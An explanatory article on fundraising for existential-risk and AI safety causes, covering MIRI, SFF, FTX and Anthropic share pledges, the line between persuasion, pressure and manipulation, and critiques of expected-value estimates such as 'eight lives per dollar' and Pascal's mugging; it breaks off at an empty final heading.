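# Fundraising on existential risk, and donation pressure in the rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety movements

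## Who asks for money, who gives it, and what counts as pressure

Fundraising on existential risk means asking for donations by arguing that the money will make human extinction, or some other permanent catastrophe, less likely. Nonprofits have done this since about 2000. Most of them focus on artificial intelligence, and many are in or near the San Francisco Bay Area. Their donors have included students and billionaires. Critics say that some appeals rely on fear and guilt, or on calculations that nobody can check. Defenders answer that the danger is real, that work on it needs funding, and that the people asking believe what they say.

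Existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, a definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2002. A permanent world dictatorship might therefore qualify even if everyone survived it, while a war that killed a billion people would not if the survivors could rebuild.

Most of the appeals also rely on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

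EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A project with a 10 per cent chance of saving 50 lives and a 90 per cent chance of saving none has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0, or 5 lives. On this measure it beats a project that is certain to save four, even though it will probably save nobody. If the whole human future is at stake, the value of success is so large that even a very small probability of achieving it can give a very large expected value. Much of the argument over these appeals is about whether anyone should act on an expected value reached this way.

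### The organisations

The oldest of the organisations is the Singularity Institute, which the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with two backers in 2000. The founders at first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but within a few years they came to think it dangerous. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. For most of its history, its staff did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. At the end of 2024, MIRI said that this research had gone far too slowly and that its staff now worked to inform policymakers and the public, because it believed catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended the most advanced AI research.

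Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason better drew many of the first readers to LessWrong, a blog that opened in 2009. The rationalist community is made up of the people and groups that grew up around it. Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement with many of the same members. The Centre for Effective Altruism defines it as a philosophy of combining compassion with evidence to find the most effective ways to help others. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) quotes this definition before attacking the movement. Effective altruists give to malaria nets and animal welfare as well as to AI safety, and many promise to give away a tenth of their income.

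The people who ask for money, give it and judge the requests have always been a small group. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors. It looked at the Singularity Institute early on and did not recommend it. Karnofsky later co-founded Open Philanthropy, which mainly gave away money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Karnofsky now works at the AI company Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, according to Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

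The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". Organisations apply to it, a changing panel of assessors recommends grants through a procedure called the S-Process, and a few rich donors provide the money. The main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

### Where the money came from

In early 2011, staff at the Singularity Institute told Karnofsky, who interviewed them for GiveWell, that it cost about $500,000 a year to run. They said it had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. If these rough spoken figures are about right, Thiel provided between a third and a half of the income. The chief operating officer later supplied an exact figure for 2009 of $631,794 in gross receipts. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year, and some of the researchers got room and board plus $1,500 a month.

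The institute also ran a fellows programme, in which interested people came to stay for a few months. The staff told Karnofsky that it had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". This doesn't prove pressure, since people who get to know the work may well want to support it, but it does mean that the institute's social life and its income were connected from early on. The staff weren't pleading for money in that conversation. They told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more, though a full project to build a safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

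Tallinn was already a donor. According to the staff, he had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found nobody.

Over the next decade, large donors became the main source of money. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI about $7.7 million over two years in 2020, and in 2021 MIRI announced a gift of cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million from an anonymous supporter. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, more than ten times its 2011 budget, but it held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. MIRI (2025) attributed this to the generous support it received in 2020 and 2021. The SFF grew over the same period. It began in 2019 with about $2 million originally from Tallinn, and *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) announced a single round of $8 million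 to $12 million from Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly a still richer patron. He had promised to give his fortune away through EA channels, and in 2022 his foundation opened a Future Fund that made grants on a scale new to the field. FTX collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years for fraud. Nonprofits that had counted on promised grants did not get them, and FTX's bankruptcy administrators tried to recover money already paid, including from some recipients who had spent it. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the administrators wanted nearly $5 million back from Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. Lightcone made a large public appeal for donations at the end of that year.

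MIRI gave a reason other than FTX for its return to public appeals. Its 2024 update reported reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, and no urgent need. But its managers had switched from research to campaigning and did not know which of their old funders would support the new work. They asked for donations partly to gauge how much they could plan to do. When a reader complained that the post contained hardly any account of the year's work, a member of the communications team agreed and added that donors could reasonably wait for a proper call for funds the next year. MIRI made that call in 2025, in its first fundraising drive for six years.

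The big donors have themselves pushed organisations to seek money from the public again. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced matching pledges, under which a funder promises to add to outside donations at a set rate up to a limit. Applicants who agreed to take some of their money this way received a boost in the evaluation, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the fund tells applicants to name the deadline by which they will raise the outside money. One of its aims, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, is more diverse funding, which is sensible for a field that FTX had harmed. The scheme also means that some of the deadlines and matching offers that small donors see exist because a large donor rewards charities for making them.

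None of this came from a shortage of money among the largest funders. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts about $34 million in SFF grants for 2025, 86 per cent of it for AI. The fund expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main round of 2026, but distributed $63.64 million, from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

### Shares in AI companies

The newest source of money is AI company staff. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports from the company's filings that about half of its employees take part in a programme for donating shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer employees. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which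 would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. Four days after trading began, the price was under $88.

Little of this has reached a charity, and most holders cannot sell their shares for up to 180 days. The seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

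Nobody knows how much of the money from Anthropic's IPO will go to work on existential risk. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the charities preparing for it include one that sends cash to poor households and one that funds research on the welfare of wild animals. The director of the second said that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. It is doubtful that they can act on this lesson, since many of the new donors will hold the same stock. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on what those companies are worth.

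METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The same article suggests that MIRI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, are unlikely to see much of the Anthropic money. If that is right, the groups with the most frightening message will have the greatest need to keep asking the general public for donations. They can still get some money from rich donors, though. The SFF's 2026 round included nearly $1.5 million for PauseAI's global organisation.

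Charities are already seeking donations before the shares can be sold. In mid-2026 an adviser to wealthy donors wrote, in *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, that employees of the leading AI companies reported getting up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers. The employees suspected that the senders were harvesting or guessing their addresses. *美国“韩红”们，提前开抢OA上市的慈善红利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, adds that charities were courting donors at San Francisco parties and advertising for fundraisers who knew Anthropic staff. It credits the 20-email figure to the adviser Jack Lewars, so both accounts may well rest on his conversations.

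The adviser objects on practical grounds, arguing that cold emails almost never succeed and that a flood of them makes people wary of giving to anything. He offers no figures, and he earns his living from the alternative, in which donors go through advisers and evaluators they trust. Fundraising had nevertheless changed a great deal since 2011, when a handful of believers supported one institute. By 2026, fundraisers were eager to meet a few thousand employees.

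### Persuasion, pressure and manipulation

Persuasion is giving people reasons and leaving them free to weigh them. Donation pressure is influence that makes refusing to give harder through guilt, fear or loss of standing, apart from any reasons to give. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness instead of giving them reasons.

Suppose a small AI safety nonprofit wants $100 from a supporter called Ruth. In one version, the director sends her the budget, an explanation of what the next $10,000 would pay for, and the best argument that the project will fail. Ruth can say no without consequences. This is persuasion, even if the subject is horrifying.

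In another version, the director says the same things at a dinner among Ruth's friends, after reading out the names of those who have already given. Then he looks at her. Everything he says is true and sincere, but he is still putting pressure on her, because she now stands to lose something by refusing that has nothing to do with whether the project is any good.

Or the director emails Ruth that a matching donor will withdraw at midnight, though he knows the donor will pay anyway. He is manipulating her with a lie. He could also manipulate her with true claims. Say he knows that Ruth has panic attacks about AI and stops checking what she reads when she is frightened, so he sends her an accurate list of scientists' warnings late at night.

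The philosopher Robert Noggle's account of manipulation in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) fits both of the director's emails. Noggle argues that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should follow the evidence, for instance, and a fear should fit the danger. To manipulate people is to try to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from those standards, as the manipulator understands them. The lie about the donor manipulates Ruth's beliefs, and the midnight list manipulates her fear. On this account, a fundraiser who is terrified himself, and who thinks terror is the right response to the facts, does not manipulate anyone by passing it on, even if he is badly wrong about the facts.

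That makes sincerity a strong defence, perhaps too strong. Kate Manne, in *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive* (2014), describes a woman who sends lavish presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, which is their purpose, though she would not admit this even to herself. She seems to be manipulating her relatives, and if she is, a fundraiser can also manipulate people without consciously planning to. Some philosophers go further and count certain kinds of pressure as manipulation in themselves.

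It is useful to distinguish pressure from manipulation because they call for different evidence. To establish pressure, one has to find out what consequences refusing had, and the people who refused can often say. Manipulation is usually harder for outsiders to establish, since they seldom know what the asker believed or was trying to do. By the first test, the 20 emails a week are mostly a nuisance, because people can delete them without consequence. A fellow whose food and lodging the Singularity Institute was paying for in 2011 would have found a request for $100 harder to turn down, however gently it was made.

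## How extinction risk is turned into lives saved per dollar

To estimate how many lives a dollar saves by preventing extinction, one needs three numbers: the lives at stake (N), the fall in the probability of extinction that some piece of work brings about (Δp), and the cost of that work (B). Then:

lives saved per dollar = N × Δp ÷ B

Suppose 7 billion people are alive and a $1 million project lowers the chance of their extinction by one in a million. In expectation, the project saves 7,000 lives, or one for every $143. GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500, so by this calculation the project is at least 20 times as cost-effective. The one-in-a-million reduction is the only input that has to be guessed, because there is no record of extinctions with and without such projects to compare.

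### Eight lives per dollar

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Anna Salamon, a former NASA researcher who had gone to work for the Singularity Institute, according to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009). She gave the closing talk at the institute's annual conference in October 2009. The magazine The New Atlantis (2009) reported that she put the risk from AI at 7 per cent and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion. Its reporter called the resulting figures "especially silly".

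About twelve minutes in, Salamon divided the total benefit by the time and money it would take. She estimated that half a day of someone's time would save something like 800 lives, and added, "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." A slide behind her showed the same claim. That is about eight lives per dollar, or 12.5 cents a life.

Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it relied on many simplifications and estimates, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she also said that she had discussed it with a lot of people and that the bargain "seems robust". She thought the figure might be ten times lower if advanced AI arrived more gradually. It is hard to see how an estimate with such rough inputs could have been robust. In 2013 the blogger Alexander Kruel circulated the figure as eight lives per dollar donated to MIRI, as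 the institute was by then called. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, complained that this left out her caveats, but he also said the estimate was nowhere near as robust as she had claimed. Salamon agreed with him. She wrote that the issue now seemed more complicated to her and that she had lowered her estimate of what a donation achieved, though it was still high.

It is less clear whether Salamon meant donations to the institute at all. LessWrong readers were already arguing about the figure in 2011, in the comments on one of the institute's fundraising drives. In another discussion, a commenter who knew the talk could not remember whether the eight lives referred to the institute or to existential risk work in general. A later defender argued that Salamon had estimated the value of AI turning out well, and that the institute was studying only one way to achieve that.

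In her sentence she mentions "funding" without naming a recipient, and dividing a total by all the hours and dollars gives an average for a whole field. But she was on the institute's staff, speaking at its conference, and she ended by asking people to fund AI research and the institute. Most likely, she made an estimate for the field and offered it as a reason to support her employer. At least one reader in 2011 took it that way and wrote that if the claim was true, he would be spending his money on the institute. Another thought any back-of-the-envelope calculation with such a result was probably wrong.

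### What the figure requires

The claim implies that each dollar lowers the chance of extinction by about one in a billion, since eight lives are about that share of 7 billion. At that rate, the institute's 2011 budget of about $500,000 would have had to lower the chance by about 1 in 1,750, or 0.06 percentage points. If the total risk was 7 per cent, the institute would have been removing about 1/120 of it every year.

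One commenter did nearly the same calculation in 2011, got 1 in 2,000, and said it didn't sound obviously crazy. The commenter added that the figure was higher than an organisation deserved merely for claiming to reduce extinction risk. Another commenter thought no credible method could give an answer even ten times lower.

The bigger MIRI's budget, the more it must reduce the risk of extinction to save eight lives per dollar. MIRI projected spending of about $8 million for 2026, when about 8.2 billion people were alive. At eight lives per dollar, that year's work would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, or 1 in 128. MIRI's managers think the danger is far greater than 7 per cent, which leaves more room to reduce it, but they also think that only a joint halt by governments is likely to avert it. Saving eight lives per dollar would then require roughly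 a 1 in 128 chance that a single year of MIRI's work brings about a halt that would not otherwise happen. MIRI need not defend a figure from 2009, and a donor might reasonably give on much longer odds, since even a chance of 1 in 100,000 puts the cost per life at only about $98.

Nearly all the disagreement is over Δp. Reasonable people can differ a thousandfold about how much a small nonprofit changes the odds of extinction, but by no more than a few per cent about how many humans are alive.

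### From the cause to the group

A single Δp also combines several beliefs. Ruth, deciding whether to give $100 to her small AI safety nonprofit, might be convinced that AI could kill everyone. She would still have to believe that somebody can do something about it, that this group's approach is right, that its staff are good at it, and that her $100 would add to their work rather than just save another donor $100. If she puts the risk at 10 per cent and thinks a well-run group with the right approach could remove a thousandth of it, Δp is 1 in 10,000. If she gives each of the last three beliefs a 50 per cent chance of being true, Δp falls to 1 in 80,000. An appeal with nine pages on the danger and one on the group would mostly argue for what she already believes.

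MIRI's history shows how much the estimate depends on the later steps. For most of its existence, donors paid for technical research that MIRI later judged far too slow. Donors who were right about the danger could still have overestimated what the research would achieve. That outcome doesn't prove the early donations were a bad bet, because long shots usually fail.

The average effect of work in a field also differs from the effect of adding to it. Taylor (2022), in *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, divided the chance that all researchers together would avert a disaster by the number of researchers. A commenter pointed out that 500 people would probably achieve more than half of what 1,000 do, because the most promising work gets done first. If 1,000 people cut the risk by 10 percentage points and 500 would have cut it by 7, the second 500 add 3 points, or 0.006 each, compared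 with an average of 0.01 across all 1,000. The next recruit would probably add less still. Taylor's estimate now includes a correction for this. The same is broadly true of money, although a donation can achieve more than the average if it stops a good group from closing.

### Counting people who are not yet born

Salamon counted only people alive at the time. The much larger numbers in this field come from adding future generations, and the classic statement is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and that 10 billion people could live around each. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means losing more than 10 trillion potential lives. If people could exist as computer simulations, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives per second.

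Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put safety ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes very little of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

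The conclusion is much weaker for someone who thinks that people who never come to exist have lost nothing. Bostrom estimated that for people alive in 2003, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some 6 billion lives, a disaster he placed in the same range as world poverty and disease. He added that people alive then would also have an enormous amount to lose if some of them might live long enough to benefit from space colonization. But that would also give them a reason to want the necessary technology quickly, before they die of old age.

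In a 2013 paper he used a more cautious figure of a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives. With that figure, Salamon's one in a billion per dollar saves about 11 million lives instead of eight. To save eight lives per dollar, the Singularity Institute of 2011 would have needed to cut the risk by only 1 in 2.5 billion over a year. With this many future lives at stake, almost any project with a chance of helping saves more expected lives per dollar than malaria nets, which is why the problem of Pascal's mugging comes up so often in this debate.

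The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed criticism of such sums in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He grants for the sake of argument that future people count in full, but argues that N is far too big. His first point is that humanity faces the risk anew every century. To reach 10¹⁶ lives, it has to survive 10 million centuries. Even a one in 100 million chance of that requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century, but the estimates he cites for the present century are mostly 15 to 20 per cent. A tiny reduction in the total risk may therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, most of it in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

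His second point concerns all the other ways humanity could die out. If the risk of extinction, r, is the same in every century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r) ÷ r. At a risk of 20 per cent, that is four centuries. With a billion people per century, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives fall to 4 billion, fewer than are alive today. At 1 per cent, they fall to about 100 billion. On this model, a fundraiser who says that every century is extremely dangerous weakens the case for saving the future, because a higher risk in every century means fewer expected future lives.

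Thorstad applies this to a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would lower the risk from engineered pandemics by one per cent of its current level. One version of that estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a total extinction risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers the pandemic risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. His benchmark for good global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

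The third point is about birth rates, which are below replacement level in most rich countries and falling elsewhere. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if current trends continue, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That would make N about four or five times the present population, whereas Bostrom's figure is more than a million times the present population.

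*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the risk might not stay constant. Humanity could get through a dangerous period and reach a state in which extinction is very unlikely, for instance after settling other planets. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of this leaves 10¹³ expected lives out of 10¹⁶, and Thorstad's original paper mostly leaves the possibility aside. The reply is right about the arithmetic, but its result depends on the probability of a permanently safe future, which is at least as hard to estimate as Δp. None of this affects Salamon's figure much, because she didn't need to count future generations to reach it.

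### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), Michael Dickens, who publishes long explanations of his own donations, answered no. He wrote that nobody could say with anything like GiveWell's rigour how much giving a particular group $10 million would reduce the risk. He thought a rough estimate was possible, but that readers would disagree about the made-up inputs, and changing them would radically change the result.

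In a model he built in 2024, donations to AI policy were about three times as cost-effective as donations to technical research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio to over a thousand. He had chosen policy before he built the model, and he said that if the result had contradicted his choice, he would have tried changing the model first.

Hazem (2026), in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, made a fuller attempt. The author, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing a career and worked through the sums with the AI model Claude. The main inputs were:

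- a 0.75 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe;
- a 5 per cent cut in that risk for each doubling of all the safety research done so far;
- a 30 per cent allowance for the part of the work that nobody else would have done;
- about 90 billion lives at stake, after discounting future generations for other dangers.

On these inputs, one new researcher does as much good as someone who gives $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. The figure drops to about $2.5 million with the 0.38 per cent risk that a panel of successful forecasters gave in a 2022 tournament. The 5 per cent came from a forum comment and the 30 per cent from the author's judgement.

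In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group credited with the 0.75 per cent estimate, pointed out that the group had estimated 25 per cent. The author did not know where the wrong number had come from. The result rises in proportion to this input, so the correction alone would raise it from $5.1 million to about $170 million. The author left the post up to illustrate what sceptical assumptions imply, and warned that other numbers in it were probably wrong too. The error ran against the author's conclusion, but it was 33-fold and nobody noticed it for a month, so the estimate is not much of a guide to how much to give.

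The range in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) is even wider. The low estimate is one life saved per year of a researcher's work, and the middle estimate is one life per five minutes of work, or roughly 25,000 a year.

Economists can avoid part of the problem by asking how much a whole country should be willing to pay to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which could justify spending about 5 per cent of national income a year for twenty years. His basic case gives no weight to future generations, but it assumes that spending can remove up to half of the risk. If spending could remove at most a tenth, the best amount to spend would be zero.

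A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a post about Jones's result, objected that GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than $10 million. This is a fair warning to donors, because Jones works out the most that Americans should pay for their own safety, while a donor comparing charities needs to know what it costs to save a life.

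Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, gives donors only a relative figure. It says it can typically offer them AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal ones made by its main partner, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Grantmakers can probably rank grants better than they can estimate the cost of saving a life, but a relative figure doesn't show whether any of the grants achieve anything.

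All these figures assume that the work does no harm, but *When is AI safety research harmful?* describes how it might. Research that makes AI systems do what people want also makes them more useful, so companies are more likely to release them. If safety is very hard, a system that everyone believes to be safe may not be. A commenter on Hazem's estimate thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development.

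Another commenter there quoted the default settings that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, uses for a small AI safety project: a 96.4 per cent chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70 per cent chance that it is good. The project then has about a 2.5 per cent chance of helping and a 1.1 per cent chance of doing harm. If the harm would be as large as the help, it cancels a little under half of the expected benefit. If it would be more than about two and a third times as large, the expected value is negative, and counting future generations makes the donation look worse.

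## Whether a tiny chance of averting catastrophe is a reason to give

With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, a donor seems to need hardly any confidence in a charity before giving to it. The argument runs like this:

1. Extinction would destroy something of enormous value.
2. A gift to a group that works to prevent extinction has some chance of making the difference, and any chance is greater than zero.
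3. The value of a gift is its expected value, so a tiny chance of an enormous good can be worth more than a modest good that is certain.
4. The gift therefore does more good than the same money given to an ordinary charity.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three, because a chance above zero may still be too small. If $5,000 spent on malaria nets saves one life, then $5,000 spent on preventing extinction needs a better than 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives to save more on average. That chance is tiny, but the donor still has to know that the charity's chance is higher. Dylan Matthews, a journalist quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), doubted that anyone could tell a reduction in risk with more than a dozen zeros after the decimal point from one with more than fifty. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, answered that critics can't just keep adding zeros,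 because a probability that small implies extraordinary certainty that the work will fail.

### The mugger

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

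The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an expected value calculation needs a number for the chance that the stranger is telling the truth. One standard method gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability. It takes the shortest computer program that could describe a hypothesis and halves the probability for every extra bit of length. But a very short program can produce a gigantic number, so the stranger can raise the stakes much faster than the method lowers the probability. Yudkowsky supposed a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as there are letters in the Bible. Multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives practically 3^^^^3. This reasoning implies that the victim should pay, and should pay again when someone else names a bigger number.

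The name comes from Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God's existence because the reward, if he exists, is infinite. Yudkowsky thought this easy to answer, because other possible gods might give an infinite reward for the opposite behaviour, and the infinities cancel out. Large finite numbers don't cancel so neatly. A reader objected that paying the stranger might be just as likely to kill people as to save them. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict, and that with so many lives at stake, even the slightest imbalance decides the matter.

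Yudkowsky offered no solution. He was worried about AI, because a person would laugh the stranger off but a machine that strictly followed the calculation would pay. He wrote that he would rather question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. Bostrom's later dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, makes Pascal himself the victim. The mugger, who assures Pascal that his own powers are finite, leaves with Pascal's wallet.

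### Karnofsky's correction

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued that an extravagant claim with little evidence behind it should lower a donor's trust in the estimate. He started with online reviews. Few people would prefer a new restaurant with three five-star reviews to an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A beer-rating site he cites adds ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. Adding the same ten reviews to each restaurant's gives the new one a score of 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

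The same can be done with charities. Before hearing any claim, a donor has some idea of how much good actions usually do, which statisticians call a prior. Suppose it is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the units are simply standard deviations. Someone then estimates that a gift is worth X, and the error in this estimate has a standard deviation of s. The best guess is an average of 0 and X, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

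corrected value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) ÷ (1 + 1/s²) = X ÷ (1 + s²)

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. If the claimed value, X, is 10 and the error in the estimate, s, is 1, the corrected value is 5. But the error usually grows with the claim. If the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice X, then s is about as large as X, and the corrected value is X ÷ (1 + X²). Once X exceeds 1, this corrected value falls as X grows.

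Karnofsky contrasted this with a discount that sounds very cautious, in which the donor assumes a 99.99 per cent chance that the estimate is worthless and so divides the estimate by 10,000.

| Claimed value (X) | Counted at 1 in 10,000 | After Karnofsky's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

With the fixed discount, the mugger can always win by naming a larger number. With the correction, a larger number makes his case worse.

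That result depends heavily on the prior being a bell curve. Ten standard deviations from the mean, the curve is about 10²² times lower than at its centre, so the prior practically rules out an extreme success before anyone looks at the evidence. Some actions, such as the eradication of smallpox, have done vastly more good than most. A prior with fatter tails gives such successes a higher probability.

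Suppose a claim is either exactly right or worthless. If a claim 100 times as large is 1,000 times less likely to be right, it deserves a tenth as much weight as the smaller one. If it is only 10 times less likely to be right, it deserves ten times as much weight, and the mugger can again succeed by making a larger claim. The dispute is therefore about how fast credibility falls as claims grow, and for extinction there is no record of past claims from which to find out.

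The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, made a version of this objection in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He agreed that rough estimates need adjusting, but said that neither the bell curve nor the log-normal curve fits the mugging case. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about a similar correction, argued that the correction matters only if the errors are about as large as the real differences between charities. If the best charities are far enough ahead, ordinary errors will barely change the ranking.

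The choice of prior matters even for charities with plenty of data. David Barry, another of Karnofsky's commenters, took an estimate of $100 per life saved by treating a parasitic disease and assumed it was in the top 5 per cent. A typical charity of this kind then spends about $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95 per cent differ 10,000-fold in cost, but about $260 if they differ only tenfold.

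Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula. He also argued that if donors gave to whichever charity had the highest estimate, however shaky, a charity would have no reason to publish details that might lower its estimate. Donors would also have little reason to pay for a sceptical investigation of a cause that already looked far better than the rest. This practical argument seems to me the stronger half of his case, because it applies whatever the true distribution is.

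GiveWell (2010) set two conditions for work on existential risk: it should do more for humanity's survival than everyday good works do, and its chance of success should be large enough that supporting it doesn't amount to paying Pascal's mugger. None of the ideas GiveWell had heard met both. Two years later, Karnofsky still called reducing such risks a relatively promising area for donors.

### The case for accepting the gamble

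Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than any certain good if the outcome is good enough. The view has serious defenders, including Hayden Wilkinson in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022). The main reason to take it seriously is that the alternatives are also hard to believe.

A 99 per cent chance of saving 100,000 people looks better than the certainty of saving 100. A roughly 98 per cent chance of saving 100 million looks better still. Each swap multiplies the number of lives by a thousand and cuts the probability by one per cent of its current level. After about 2,750 swaps, the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. If every swap is an improvement, and if A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the one-in-a-trillion chance is better than saving 100 people for certain.

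In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that one must either accept the gamble, refuse some swap along the way, or give up the principle that links the swaps.

Refusing a swap can mean putting a ceiling on value. Suppose the value of saving n people is n ÷ (n + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The mugger then can't promise enough to make up for his implausibility. But saving 100 million people for certain is worth 0.9901, while a 99 per cent chance of saving any number of people is worth less than 0.99. A donor with these values would turn down a 99 per cent chance of saving the whole human future to be sure of saving 100 million people.

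Another possibility is to ignore any probability below some threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends this by arguing that such probabilities violate an assumption behind expected utility theory, though it concedes that the threshold is a bit arbitrary. The idea makes some sense, because averages are a good guide to gambles that people take many times, but a one-in-a-trillion chance will almost certainly never come up in anyone's life.

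But a threshold makes the answer depend on how donors divide up the money. Suppose the threshold is one in a million. One donor who gives $1 million for a 1 in 100,000 chance of success may count that chance. If a thousand donors give $1,000 each to the same project, each has a 1 in 100 million chance of making the difference, so each should refuse to give. Overcoming Bias' *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* compares work on extinction with campaigning in an election, where one person also has little chance of changing the result. It finds no clear point between the two at which to stop trusting expected value.

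*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely insure or protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks. This is a good reply to anyone who calls every small probability a Pascal's mugging. It is less helpful for judging the chance that a donation works, since nobody has records of averted extinctions comparable to insurers' records of accidents.

Even a convinced fanatic could refuse to give the stranger in the alley five dollars. Almost any other use of the money also has some chance of affecting the long-term future, so the stranger would have to offer the best available chance of a vast good. The same applies to a charity. A donor who accepts all of this reasoning still has to compare the charity's small chance of success with those of the alternatives, and that takes evidence about the people who would spend the money.

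### Who made the argument

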